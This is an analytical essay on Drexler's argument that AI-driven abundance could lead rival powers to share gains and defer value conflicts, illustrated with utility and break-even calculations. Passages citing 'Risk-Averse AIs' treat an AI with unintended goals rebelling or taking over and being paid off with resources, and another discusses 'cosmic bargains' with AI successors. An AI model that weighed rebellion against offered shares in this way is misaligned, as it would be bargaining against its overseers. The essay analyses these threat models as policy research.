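# Abundance from Advanced AI as a Reason for Rivals to Postpone Value Conflicts

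## The argument and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could, on some forecasts, multiply the world's resources many times. Rival states, movements and moral traditions might then each gain more from a share of the larger total than from trying to control all of it, and they could leave open whose values should shape the long-term future. Eric Drexler, an engineer who earlier worked on nanotechnology, is the main author of this argument. In his essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), he defines "Paretotopian outcomes" as futures within reach that a wide range of actors today would strongly prefer, with almost everyone better off than now and almost no one worse off. The word combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and the definition draws on his standard of improvement.

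### The argument in five steps

1. Advanced AI could enlarge the total stock of resources enormously, and soon enough for today's decision-makers to plan around the change. Drexler's usual illustration is a thousandfold increase.
2. For most parties, each further unit of resources is worth less than the one before. Moving from a good share to a dominant one therefore adds much less than moving from present holdings to a good share.
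3. An attempt to seize control (to gain enough power to decide the future without the consent of rivals) provokes resistance. The conflict could leave the challenger with nothing and could destroy the gains for everyone.
4. Most parties therefore do better, averaging over the ways things might turn out, by accepting a reasonable share than by trying to seize control.
5. Parties who disagree about what the future should be like can therefore take their shares first and leave the disagreement open.

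The first step is a forecast about technology and economics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, supports it by claiming that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The next two steps are about what people want and how rivals respond to threats. The fourth step compares a gamble with a safer option, so whether it holds depends on the size of the gains, how they are shared and the odds of winning.

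Step 5 goes further than Drexler's essay, which deals almost entirely with resources. Two governments could agree on how to divide energy and land, but each could still want to decide how the other's citizens live. Step 5 follows from step 4 only with the added premise that each party can pursue its own values within its own share, at least for a time.

Drexler's argument also depends on timing. He notes that the world economy has typically grown by around 3.5% a year. At that rate a thousandfold increase takes about two hundred years, and leaders along the way face a long series of small divisions, with a temptation to grab more at each one. His argument applies to leaders who face something close to a single decision about one very large expansion, and who understand the prospect before they choose. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals posted on the Effective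 Altruism Forum, lists the same requirement among the assumptions behind cooperation through abundance, saying that parties must find the forecast credible enough to act on now. It also lists the assumption that no single actor already has the power to impose an outcome alone.

### Four basic terms

A division is *zero-sum* when one party can gain only what another loses. If two sisters inherit a field, every hectare one takes is a hectare the other goes without, whether the field has ten hectares or ten thousand. Drexler accepts that dividing a fixed total is zero-sum, but he holds that growth lowers the stakes of the division.

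The stakes fall because of *diminishing marginal utility*, which means that each further unit of resources is worth less to its holder than the one before. Drexler represents this with a logarithm, so equal ratios count as equal gains. On that scale, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If value rose in proportion to money, the larger gain would be worth a thousand times as much as the smaller.

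A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Suppose the sisters hold five hectares each and drain a marsh that adds five more in total. If they end up with seven and eight hectares, the change is a Pareto improvement because both have gained. If they end up with eleven and four, it is not, because one sister has lost a hectare even though the family has more land than before.

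The Pareto standard is both too strict and too lax in practice. It is too strict because, among many people with different preferences, someone nearly always loses something from a change. *Exploring Cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that insisting on strict Pareto improvements blocks many changes that would be improvements overall. Drexler's "almost everyone" loosens this requirement. The standard is too lax because it accepts a division of 9.9 hectares to 5.1, which the sister with 5.1 may well refuse. According to the notes of *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, a seminar with the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Mark Miller, Miller said that a party that gains only a little will often fight a deal out of a desire for fairness. Drexler therefore speaks of outcomes that the parties see as reasonably fair, which is a vaguer but more demanding standard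 than Pareto's.

*Lock-in* is a state in which one set of values or rulers can no longer be displaced. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may desert, but a dictator whose soldiers and officials were AI systems built for permanent loyalty would not have that weakness. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives this example and also describes lock-in by agreement, in which two states could bind their automated armed forces to a treaty that neither can leave, even if both come to regret it. A deal to share the future could therefore lock in values or rulers as firmly as a conquest if its drafters made it impossible to revise.

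### Who the rivals are and what they would postpone

Drexler's essay names individuals, corporations and nation-states as the competing actors. In an earlier talk he was more specific, saying he wanted policies that the US military, the Communist Party of China and billionaires could all accept and that would also make the rural poor well-off. Religions and political ideologies also count as competitors, since each has a value system, a set of aims and moral convictions by which its followers rank possible futures. Moral theories are involved less directly, since agreements are made by the governments or foundations that act on a theory such as utilitarianism or reject it.

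Writers disagree about whether AI systems are themselves among the rivals. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later synthesis of his articles, treats intelligence as a resource that people can steer through well-designed organisations, without building agents that pursue aims of their own. On that view, AI creates the gains but is not a party that claims a share of them. *Gaming the Future*, a book that Allison Duettmann wrote with Miller and Christine Peterson and updated in 2024, counts AI systems among the parties. In *2. OVERVIEW*, the chapter on the Foresight Institute's site that outlines the original book, they expect a growing number of software entities to join humans and institutions as players, some with wants very alien to ours. *Mapping Positive Visions* includes a more extreme version called "cosmic bargains", in which humanity accepts a limited part of the universe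 from its AI successors in return for survival and the chance to flourish there. Humans may be the weaker party in such a bargain, which raises the question of whether the AI successors would have any reason to leave them a share.

People can postpone a conflict of values without giving up their convictions. A religious community could keep its own laws and schools, argue for its faith and seek converts, while taking no step that would permanently bind everyone else. Rival powers could write revision dates into their treaties. *Mapping Positive Visions* uses the term "waypoint futures" for intermediate states like these, in which people keep their options open because they do not yet know enough to make permanent choices.

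Rivals could postpone some decisions only by making others early. Star systems may be easy to defend once someone has settled them, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the first allocation could last indefinitely and recommends international agreements well before the race to settle them begins. It also argues for early agreements to share power. A few questions of value need at least provisional answers early. If companies build large numbers of digital minds that might be conscious, legislators will need some rule about their treatment, even if the philosophical questions are unsettled. The parties can postpone the final answer only if the provisional rules leave room for one.

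### How Drexler developed the idea

Drexler wrote about abundance before he tied it to AI. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), he argued that atomically precise manufacturing, which builds products by controlling the arrangement of individual atoms, would let people make far more of what they want at lower cost. In 2018 he gave a talk, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, at a London conference on effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. He argued there that AI would drive abundance by automating research and development, including the development of AI, and that the growing range of AI services would then expand production.

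Much of the talk was about a political obstacle. Governments do not plan how to share gains that they regard as science fiction. Drexler distinguished "realistic" technologies, which physics and engineering show to be possible, from "credible" ones, which policymakers take seriously, and said that the two sets did not overlap. He proposed finding, for each realistic technology, a tamer counterpart that raises similar opportunities, risks and policy questions but that officials can discuss without embarrassment.

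| What Drexler considered realistic | What officials could already discuss |
|---|---|
| AI services at a superintelligent level | Wide use of high-end AI |
| Production limited only by physics | Strong, scalable automation |
| Energy on the scale of the solar system (10²⁶ watts) | Very cheap solar power |
| Materials from across the solar system | Asteroid mining |
| Absolute defensive stability | Greater defensive stability |

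Once they had these counterparts, people outside official negotiations could begin what diplomats call track-two work, drafting agreements, writing scenarios and learning the concerns of very different groups in those groups' own language. Military and civilian planners could then keep the results as contingency plans without believing they would ever need them. Drexler expected reality to deliver "a hard shove" eventually, discrediting the assumptions behind existing policy. Leaders would then find an alternative already worked out, and each would know that the others had seen it too.

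He suggested that in a future of great abundance, a fight over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd. But governments contest those waters for military position and national standing as well as for fish and gas, so cheap resources would weaken only part of the motive.

The August 2024 essay leaves out most of this political plan and concentrates on incentives. Drexler adds that some desires can be satisfied completely and that information goods are non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of a program leaves no less of it for others. The essay is part of his online series *AI Prospects*, which, according to its opening article, aims to show that a better understanding of the options could align interests that now seem opposed. The series archive lists companion pieces on transparency between rivals (July 2024), preparing national strategies for a change of course (December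 2024), and the dangers of an AI arms race (May 2025).

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* combines these pieces and adds a second pressure towards cooperation. Drexler argues that no one can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because no one knows how fast algorithms will improve, what rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI-equipped powers would go. This strengthens step 3 considerably, since it gives even a leading power a reason to doubt its chances. The paper also returns to the 2018 plan, in which analysts can prepare options that their leaders have not endorsed, and those options become available when the old consensus breaks down. He now allows that continued military competition might help, if a state uses the resulting leverage to make adversaries recognise their own interests rather than to extract concessions.

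### The parallel argument in *Gaming the Future*

Duettmann, Peterson and Miller also start with rivals who hold different values, but they rely much less on a sudden jump in resources. They explain in the overview that people tend to consent only to exchanges they expect to benefit from, so as a rule of thumb, voluntary exchanges move a civilisation in directions that are better for each party by its own standards. Over thousands of years, institutions such as property, prices and contracts have made more of these exchanges possible. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller want better tools of the same kind, along with defences against anyone who would end the process by force.

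In the notes of his seminar with Hanson, Miller explains that he stopped using Drexler's term "paretotopia" because it implies a state that one can reach. He prefers "paretotropism", by analogy with the way plants grow towards light, because it describes a continuing movement. For Drexler's purposes, the parties have to agree on a picture of a future they would all like much better than the present, whereas for Miller's they need to agree only on rules for the next round of exchanges. *Iterate the Game*, the book's last chapter, accordingly recommends setting initial conditions and letting the outcome adapt to what people learn later.

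That chapter applies a version of step 4 to people not yet born. It argues that future players will keep an inherited arrangement if they expect more from using it than from gambling on its overthrow. The chapter also quotes a calculation by Hanson that poses a serious difficulty for step 1. If income merely doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰, but the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth must therefore slow, and unless some central power limits reproduction, fast-growing groups will multiply until most of their descendants are back near subsistence. The chapter replies that subsistence need not involve suffering and that large pockets of surplus could survive. Even so, if Hanson is right, abundance per person will be long but temporary, and parties who care about the very distant future have less reason to be content with a share of it.

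### What Drexler does not claim

Drexler does not expect abundance to end rivalry. In the synthesis he writes that it can "blunt incentives for existential gambles", but also that "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." A state with no wish to conquer its neighbour may still arm because it cannot be sure of the neighbour's intentions, and its weapons then give the neighbour a reason to arm as well. To escape this pattern, Drexler says, rivals need defences that work and ways to verify that no one is preparing to strike. In the 2024 essay he states that defensive stability is possible even when one side is much richer than the other, but leaves the supporting analysis for elsewhere. Step 4 depends on this claim, since a promised share is worth little to a party that cannot protect it.

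He thinks religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have become causes of conflict in their own right, and that their effects would persist even if competition for resources vanished. He also concedes that the desire for power over other people would remain a problem under abundance.

He describes his work as conditional analysis, in which he assumes a good outcome and reasons back to what it would require, without estimating how likely it is. He declines to say whether any realistic future would be better overall than the present, because he expects deep disruption in every scenario with very capable technology. This fits poorly with his definition of a Paretotopian outcome, which compares a future with the current state of the world. The argument is easier to defend if it compares futures that are still available, some with shared gains and others with a struggle for control.

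## The arithmetic of sharing against seizing

Whether a party does better by sharing than by trying to seize control depends on how much it values its agreed share, how much more it would have after winning, and what it would have left after a failed attempt. Drexler gave numbers for the first two but described failure only in general terms, as conflict and loss, even though the result depends heavily on what failure would involve.

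### The two-party model

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, parties A and B divide 1 unit of resources. Suppose each starts with 0.5, and the total then grows either by half or a thousandfold. On Drexler's logarithmic scale, with the starting position set to zero, a party holding x has a utility of ln(x/0.5), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of the new total | Holdings after 1.5-fold growth | Utility | Holdings after 1,000-fold growth | Utility |
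|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | −1.20 | 100 | 5.30 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 500 | 6.91 |
| 90% | 1.35 | 0.99 | 900 | 7.50 |

In the top row, a party left with 10% after moderate growth has less than a third of what it started with, but after thousandfold growth the same 10% is 200 times what it started with. In the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler pointed out that someone could take a large share of a vastly expanded total and still leave everyone much better off.

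Logarithmic utility keeps the prize for taking 90% instead of 50% modest, but the prize does not shrink as the total grows. Calculated from unrounded values, it is 0.59 after both moderate and thousandfold growth, because 90% of any total is 1.8 times as much as 50% of it, and ln 1.8 = 0.59. Even taking everything would add only ln 2 = 0.69 to the value of an equal share at either scale.

Drexler's essay states that the difference becomes "relatively small", which is correct as a ratio. After 1.5-fold growth, moving from 50% to 90% is worth about one and a half times as much as the whole gain from sharing equally. After thousandfold growth, it is worth less than a tenth as much. A footnote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further, claiming that, with logarithmic utility and one large move, the marginal utility of a greater share diminishes. But the utility gained by moving from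 50% to 90% stays the same, while the gain from sharing grows. A party tempted to seize control has to take the gain from sharing into account only if its attempt puts that gain at risk.

### The break-even probability

Let S be the utility of an agreed share, W the utility of winning and F the utility of failing. A party that tries to seize control and succeeds with probability p can expect pW + (1 − p)F. Setting this equal to S and solving for p gives the break-even probability, the chance of success above which seizing beats sharing:

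p = (S − F) / (W − F)

Suppose first that a failed attempt destroys the expansion and leaves the party where it began, so that F = 0. The break-even probability is 0.41/0.99, or 0.41, after 1.5-fold growth and 6.91/7.50, or 0.92, after thousandfold growth. Two evenly matched rivals would both want to try for control after 1.5-fold growth, but neither would after thousandfold growth, even if each overestimated its chance of success at 80%.

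If the expansion goes ahead whoever wins, and the loser gets 10% of it, the gap between an equal share and losing is ln 5 = 1.61, and the gap between winning and losing is ln 9 = 2.20. Neither gap depends on the size of the total, so abundance does not change the break-even probability, which is 0.73 after both 1.5-fold and thousandfold growth.

The two cases correspond to different kinds of conflict. Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible consequence, and a war between nuclear powers might well wreck the factories and data centres that the expansion depends on. A quiet coup, or a company's capture of a government, might leave all of them running. Challengers will prefer these less destructive methods, and abundance gives them no extra reason not to use them.

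Most real attempts at seizure would risk both losing and destroying the expansion. Suppose a party is 90% sure of winning if the expansion survives the fight, but sees some chance that the fight will destroy it. With 1.5-fold growth, the chance of destruction would have to reach 48% before the party preferred an equal share. With thousandfold growth, 5% is enough. Drexler's argument can therefore rest mostly on a small risk of destroying the gains, as long as the challenger believes the risk is real.

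The expansion can also be much smaller than a thousandfold. If failure returns the party to its starting point, the break-even probability is 0.54 when the total doubles, 0.80 when it grows tenfold, 0.89 at a hundredfold, 0.92 at a thousandfold and 0.96 at a millionfold. Most of the increase comes with the first factor of ten, so someone who doubts the more extravagant forecasts about AI can still accept this part of the argument.

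### How small a share a party would accept

So far the alternative to fighting has been an equal share, but perhaps no one is offering one. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, considers how much people would have to offer an AI system to stop it from rebelling if it had goals its developers did not intend. If the system values resources in proportion to their quantity and has an even chance of taking over the universe, people must offer it more than half the universe. If each additional unit is worth less to it than the one before, they can offer much less.

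The same method gives the smallest share that a party in Drexler's model would accept. Suppose a party that tries to seize control has an even chance of taking 90%, and failure would destroy the expansion. After 1.5-fold growth, it would need about 55% of the total to accept a division instead. Two parties cannot both get 55%, so no division would keep the peace. After thousandfold growth, each needs only a little over 2%, which is still 42 times what it had at the start. Both would then be better off with any division between roughly 2:98 and 98:2 than with a gamble on seizing control.

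This supports Drexler's claim that a large expansion makes disagreements about fairness easier to manage. But if a party that fails still gets 10% of an intact expansion, a party with even odds of success needs a 30% share to accept a deal at either scale. The range of acceptable divisions is then no wider in a rich world than in a poor one.

A wide range also leaves the parties a lot to argue about. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) suggested that rivals should divide what is at stake roughly according to each side's chance of winning a fight, so a side with a 70% chance would get about 70%. He noted that the political scientist James Fearon had made the same observation about states choosing between war and negotiation. This rule gives the parties a definite point to settle on. However, a party with logarithmic utility that stands to lose an expansion would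 accept far less than its proportional share, and a rival who knows this may offer far less.

Negotiators who expect very large but uncertain growth should also promise percentages rather than fixed amounts. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that if an agent's utility has no upper limit, then for any fixed payment and any chance of success, however small, some prize is large enough to make it rebel. Suppose a party with logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, can choose between a guaranteed hundredfold increase in its holdings and an even chance of taking 90% of everything, with failure again returning it to its starting point. It would gamble once the total had grown more than about 5,600-fold. A party promised a fixed percentage would not face this growing temptation, because its payment would grow with the prize.

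### Linear and satiable values

A party with linear values always considers twice the resources twice as good. If failure destroys the expansion, its break-even probability of success is 0.29 after 1.5-fold growth and 0.56 after thousandfold growth. Further growth barely raises this figure, which approaches five-ninths, the ratio of the 50% share it gets by sharing to the 90% it gets by seizing successfully. If failure instead leaves it with 10% of the total, the break-even probability is 0.50 at every scale. Abundance gives such a party some reason for caution, but the party will still gamble whenever its chances are a little better than even.

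Some parties might be even more willing to gamble. Tomasik describes an agent who believes the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. This agent would choose a 50% chance of all the matter within reach over a guarantee of half of it, since half the matter would produce only a quarter of the value. In the two-party model, this agent's break-even probability after thousandfold growth is about 0.31, even if failure destroys the expansion. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but warns against ignoring the possibility.

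The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures the curvature of utility. It is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility, and a higher coefficient means that the value of extra resources falls faster. When the loser gets 10% of an intact expansion, the break-even probability is 0.50 with a coefficient of 0, 0.73 with a coefficient of 1, and 0.90 with a coefficient of 2. These figures don't depend on how much the total grows, because a party with a constant coefficient ranks gambles over shares of a total the same way whatever the size of the total. Diminishing marginal utility therefore makes parties more cautious, but it doesn't by itself make them more cautious as the world gets richer.

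For that to happen, the curvature has to increase with wealth, as it does for some satiable values, which a limited quantity of resources can satisfy almost completely. A simple example is u = x/(x + 1). A party with this utility is half satisfied with 1 unit and 90% satisfied with 9. If failure means getting 10%, its break-even probability rises from 0.67 after 1.5-fold growth to 0.90 after thousandfold growth.

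The figure never exceeds 0.90, however large the total becomes. Once holdings are large, the party falls short of complete satisfaction by about 1/x, so its shortfall with 10% of the total is always nine times its shortfall with 90%. But the stakes of the contest keep shrinking as the total grows. After thousandfold growth, the party is 99.0% satisfied with a tenth of the total, 99.8% satisfied with half and 99.9% satisfied with nine-tenths. Winning then gains the party very little, and a chance of about one in 750 that the fight would destroy the expansion is enough to outweigh even certain victory.

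Other satiable values level off more abruptly. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AI systems towards the utility function u = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. In an online comment, Elliott Thornley gave an example with wealth in dollars and α = 0.01. A system with $500 already has 99.3% of its maximum utility, and it would choose a sure $100 over a 63% chance of a successful rebellion. In Drexler's model, with α = 1 and the loser getting 10%, this function gives a break-even probability of 0.65 after 1.5-fold growth. After thousandfold growth, the break-even probability is so close to 1 that almost no realistic challenger would have a higher chance of winning.

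That function would make Drexler's argument very strong, but *Risk-Averse AIs* calls it a bad model of human preferences. A party with this utility function is as reluctant to risk $1,000 when it has a million dollars as when it has very little, whereas people usually become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer.

| How the party values resources | What failure leaves | Break-even, 1.5-fold growth | Break-even, 1,000-fold growth |
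|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Starting holdings | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Linear | 10% of the new total | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic | Starting holdings | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Logarithmic | 10% of the new total | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Satiable, x/(x + 1) | Starting holdings | 0.39 | 0.999 |
| Satiable, x/(x + 1) | 10% of the new total | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Abundance can therefore favour sharing in two ways. A larger expansion gives the parties more to lose if conflict would endanger the gains. It also leaves them less worth fighting for if their values saturate, meaning that resources beyond some point add little value. Anyone applying Drexler's argument to real rivals has to show that at least one of these conditions holds, using evidence about what a struggle for control would destroy or which real values a limited share could satisfy.

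### The trouble with logarithmic utility

In his talk, Drexler said he was adopting the logarithm "for illustrative purposes". Economists often use it, but it gives odd results when a gamble can end in total ruin, as a struggle for control with advanced weapons might.

With logarithmic utility, if a failed attempt left a party with nothing, the break-even probability would be 1, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The party would refuse to fight even with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing a game about avoiding a shared loss, includes a similar calculation. A player can keep 20 units for certain or gamble on keeping 40, with some chance of ending up with nothing. If the chance of losing everything is 10%, the player needs a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least 0.85 to prefer the certain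 20. At a coefficient of 1 or more, the player prefers the certain 20 however small the chance of losing everything. Few people are that cautious, since they accept a small risk of death when they drive to a shop.

The economist Charles Jones found almost the opposite when he studied whether the economic gains from AI could justify a risk of human extinction. With logarithmic utility, his models are "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk". According to a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, people with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption. The results differ because Jones counts extinction as the loss of all future utility, which is very large but finite, whereas in the game, ruin means having zero money to live on. Anyone who uses logarithmic utility therefore has to decide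 separately how bad it would be to lose everything.

Jones also found that the results change sharply when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 or more. Utility then has an upper limit, and the models justify trading very little safety for growth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth. They concluded that if the planner could not reduce the risk to zero, it might prefer not to develop transformative AI. Growth could make up for the risk only if utility had no upper limit, which they consider unrealistic.

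Drexler's argument could restrain even people with logarithmic utility, who accept large risks in Jones's model. Those people are gambling to obtain abundance, whereas a party in Drexler's model can have half of it without gambling. In a simplified one-step version of Jones's choice, a person who would accept at most a one-in-three risk of extinction for a 50-fold gain must regard extinction as about 7.8 units of utility worse than the present. If the same person were assured of half of a thousandfold expansion, they would accept only about a 4% risk of extinction to have 90% of it. So a leader could be reckless about developing AI and still be quite careful about seizing control afterwards, provided that the leader trusted the promised share and expected a failed attempt to be catastrophic.

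### How a windfall looks from the starting point

In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler questions the logarithm, which treats doubling from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal to doubling from $100 million to $200 million. He thinks most people who now have $100,000 a year for personal consumption would be far more motivated to double that amount than to double a life-changing windfall. He concludes that utility functions that ignore context miss something important, and that the perceived value of an outcome depends on a person's situation when they judge it.

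If he is right, the footnote fixes much of the weakness in his model. From today's position, the difference between half and nine-tenths of a thousandfold expansion would look smaller than 0.59. The benefit of seizing control would then shrink as the expansion grew, as it does with satiable values, and abundance would encourage sharing even when conflict did not threaten the gains.

Drexler's claim that perspective matters seems to fit well with prospect theory, the best-known theory of reference points, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position. They become less sensitive to further gains as the gains get larger, and a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them.

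Tversky and Kahneman's later figures support Drexler's argument much less. They estimated that the value of a gain is proportional to its size raised to the power 0.88, which is close to a straight line, and that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. On those figures, ignoring the theory's adjustments to probabilities, the second $100 million in Drexler's example is worth over 300 times as much as the rise from $100,000 to $200,000. Drexler expects people to value it less than that rise. After thousandfold growth, 90% of the total would be worth 68% more than an equal share, compared with only 9% more under a logarithm. If failure returned the party to its starting point, the break-even probability of success would rise from 0.34 after 1.5-fold growth to only 0.60 after thousandfold growth.

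The theory's stress on losses creates a further problem, because it means abundance can make an attempt to seize control more attractive. Suppose again that the loser gets 10% of an intact expansion. After 1.5-fold growth, that share is a painful loss from the starting point, and the break-even probability is 0.68. After thousandfold growth, even the loser is 200 times richer than before, and with no loss to fear, the break-even probability falls to 0.53.

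I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because Tversky and Kahneman's estimates came from people choosing between gambles over modest sums. No one has tested how governments feel about a thousandfold increase in resources. Drexler may well be right that ordinary people would care little about a second hundred million dollars for personal consumption, though a government or a religious movement might have projects that could use it. But his claim holds only if people's interest in further gains fades much faster than those estimates suggest, and he supports it by appealing to intuition.

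Reference points can also move, which may help Drexler more. If rivals had already agreed on equal shares and come to expect them, each might judge outcomes against its expected share instead of its present holdings. Getting 10% would then feel like a loss, even to a party that had become 200 times richer. With losses weighing 2.25 times as much as gains, the break-even probability would be 0.69. That figure would be the same at every scale, so abundance would still add no reason to share. But parties who expected a particular share would have more reason to keep to it than parties who had never agreed on one. This somewhat supports Drexler's plan to draft agreements before the expansion begins.

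Perspective affects those who resist a seizure of control as well as those who attempt it. Step 3 of the argument is that such an attempt provokes opposition. But if people compare outcomes with what they have today, a party offered 10% of a thousandfold expansion might see an enormous gain and decide not to fight. The challenger would then meet less resistance and be more likely to succeed. Drexler can't assume that challengers compare their prize with the present while their rivals compare what they are offered with a fair share.

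### One decision or many

The two-party model also shows how much depends on Drexler's condition that leaders face something close to a single decision about the whole expansion.

A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. Suppose the parties decide before each doubling whether to keep sharing equally or try for 90%, and a party that tries and fails misses only that doubling. With logarithmic utility, the break-even probability of success is ln 2/ln 3.6, or 0.54, compared with 0.92 for a single decision about the whole expansion. Later doublings don't change the calculation, because they multiply the holdings of winners and losers alike. Each party also has ten occasions to consider an attack, and its odds need to look good on only one of them for it to attack.

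The restraint almost disappears when the steps are smaller. At ordinary growth of 3.5% a year, if a failed attempt cost a party only one year's growth, about a 6% chance of success would justify trying. Real wars cost much more than that, which is one reason states don't attack each other at every opportunity. But the calculation explains why Drexler does not expect ordinary growth to have the effect he describes.

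A leader can make a fresh choice every year, however, and still believe that a war at any point would end the whole expansion. For that leader, the break-even probability at the start is 0.92, the same as if there were only one decision. Drexler's condition is therefore better understood as a claim about what each attempt would put at risk, and whether leaders look far enough ahead to see it, than as a claim about the number of decisions. In his talk he put it in terms of a decision horizon long enough to span the whole change.

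On this reading, the restraint may weaken as the expansion continues. Suppose a war would stop all further growth but leave existing wealth in place. The break-even probability then falls from 0.92 at the start to 0.78 when three doublings remain, and to 0.54 before the last doubling. Leaders would therefore have the strongest reason to keep the peace at the start, when they had gained least from it. By the end they would also already be very wealthy, so Drexler's point about windfalls seen from far below would no longer apply. If a late war could also destroy the gains and return everyone to where they began, the break-even probability would stay at 0.92 throughout. A deal made at the start is therefore more likely to last if the wealth it creates remains easy to destroy, but that vulnerability would also make each side more afraid of being attacked.

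## Why leaving values unsettled can be worth more than winning now

The calculations so far assumed that each party knows what it wants. But a government or religious movement may suspect that it would change its mind on important questions if it had longer to think. If it seizes control and permanently imposes its present programme, it loses the chance to correct its mistakes. Economists use the term *option value* for what a party gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more.

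### Option value in economics

The idea comes from the economics of conservation. A developer who leaves land alone today can still build on it next year, but nobody can bring back a wilderness once it has been built on. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper on the "irreversibility effect" that same year, showed that this asymmetry gives anyone who expects to learn more a reason to delay building.

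The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if its value turns out to be high and 60 if low, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and clearing the forest today is worth 200. If the government has to decide today, it will clear the forest, because keeping it is worth only 190 on average. If it can wait until it learns the forest's value, it will keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, which is worth 230 on average.

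Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the original model in a general form. Let K be the benefit of keeping the land wild in the later period and D the benefit of developing it then, both uncertain today. If E stands for the average over the possibilities, the option value is

E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

The first term is the owner's expected value from choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the expected value from choosing beforehand. In the forest example, the difference is 230 − 190 = 40. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns more can still make the choice they would have made anyway.

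Fisher points out that this result does not depend on risk aversion. Diminishing marginal utility does little to restrain parties with linear values, but option value could give even them a reason to wait, though only if they would learn something in the meantime. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, adds that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes means missing the best moment.

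Option value also varies widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues (2008) estimated that the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of the average amount people would pay for the improvement.

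People in these examples are unsure about forests and lakes. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies the idea to uncertainty about future preferences, which is closer to the situation of a group that does not yet know what it will want.

### A group unsure of its own values

Suppose a group thinks there is a 60% chance that its present programme is what it would endorse after reflection. A future built on the values it would endorse is worth 1 to it, and any other future is worth nothing. If the group tries to seize control, it succeeds with probability w and then locks its programme in, so it can expect 0.6w. If it waits, a rival pre-empts it with probability r. Otherwise it works out what it values and gets the future it wants, so it can expect 1 − r. It does better to wait when

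1 − r > 0.6w

Even a group that is certain to win should wait if the risk of pre-emption is below 40%. A group with an 80% chance of winning should wait if that risk is below 52%.

This makes waiting look too good, because a group that waits under an agreement will get only a share of the future. If s is the worth of that share compared with the worth of winning, the condition becomes s(1 − r) > 0.6w. In the two-party model, after thousandfold growth, an equal share was worth 92% as much as winning to a party with logarithmic utility and 56% as much to a party with linear values. With those figures and a 20% risk of pre-emption, seizing control beats waiting only if the chance of success is higher than this:

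| Confidence in present programme | Logarithmic utility | Linear values |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 60% | Waiting is always better | 0.74 |

A group with linear values that is 60% sure of its programme is therefore about as cautious as a group with logarithmic utility that has no doubts.

Doubt makes the group more cautious only if it expects to learn. A group that waited and learned nothing would spend its share on its present programme, so waiting would be worth 0.6s(1 − r). The 0.6 would then cancel from both sides of the inequality, leaving s(1 − r) > w, the same condition as for a group that is certain. Learning adds 0.4s(1 − r), which is the option value. For a group that is 90% sure, it adds only 0.1s(1 − r). A group that is certain gains nothing from keeping questions of value open, though it may still prefer a share to a gamble.

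That limits the argument, because the groups most willing to impose their values are often those with the fewest doubts. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill also question whether people with doubts would want to act on what they learned. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that years of ethical reflection would persuade them to spend the money on strangers, but still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would dismiss such reflection as senseless, expect their views to survive it, or find their more reflective selves alien. They don't offer survey evidence, but if they are right, the 40% chance of being wrong would give many real groups little reason to wait.

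A group could also seize control first and reflect afterwards. If it would learn as much in power as by waiting, seizing control is worth w instead of 0.6w, and doubt is no longer a reason to wait. Option value is then a reason to avoid lock-in but not conquest. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of their draft readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering what is truly valuable and acting on it.

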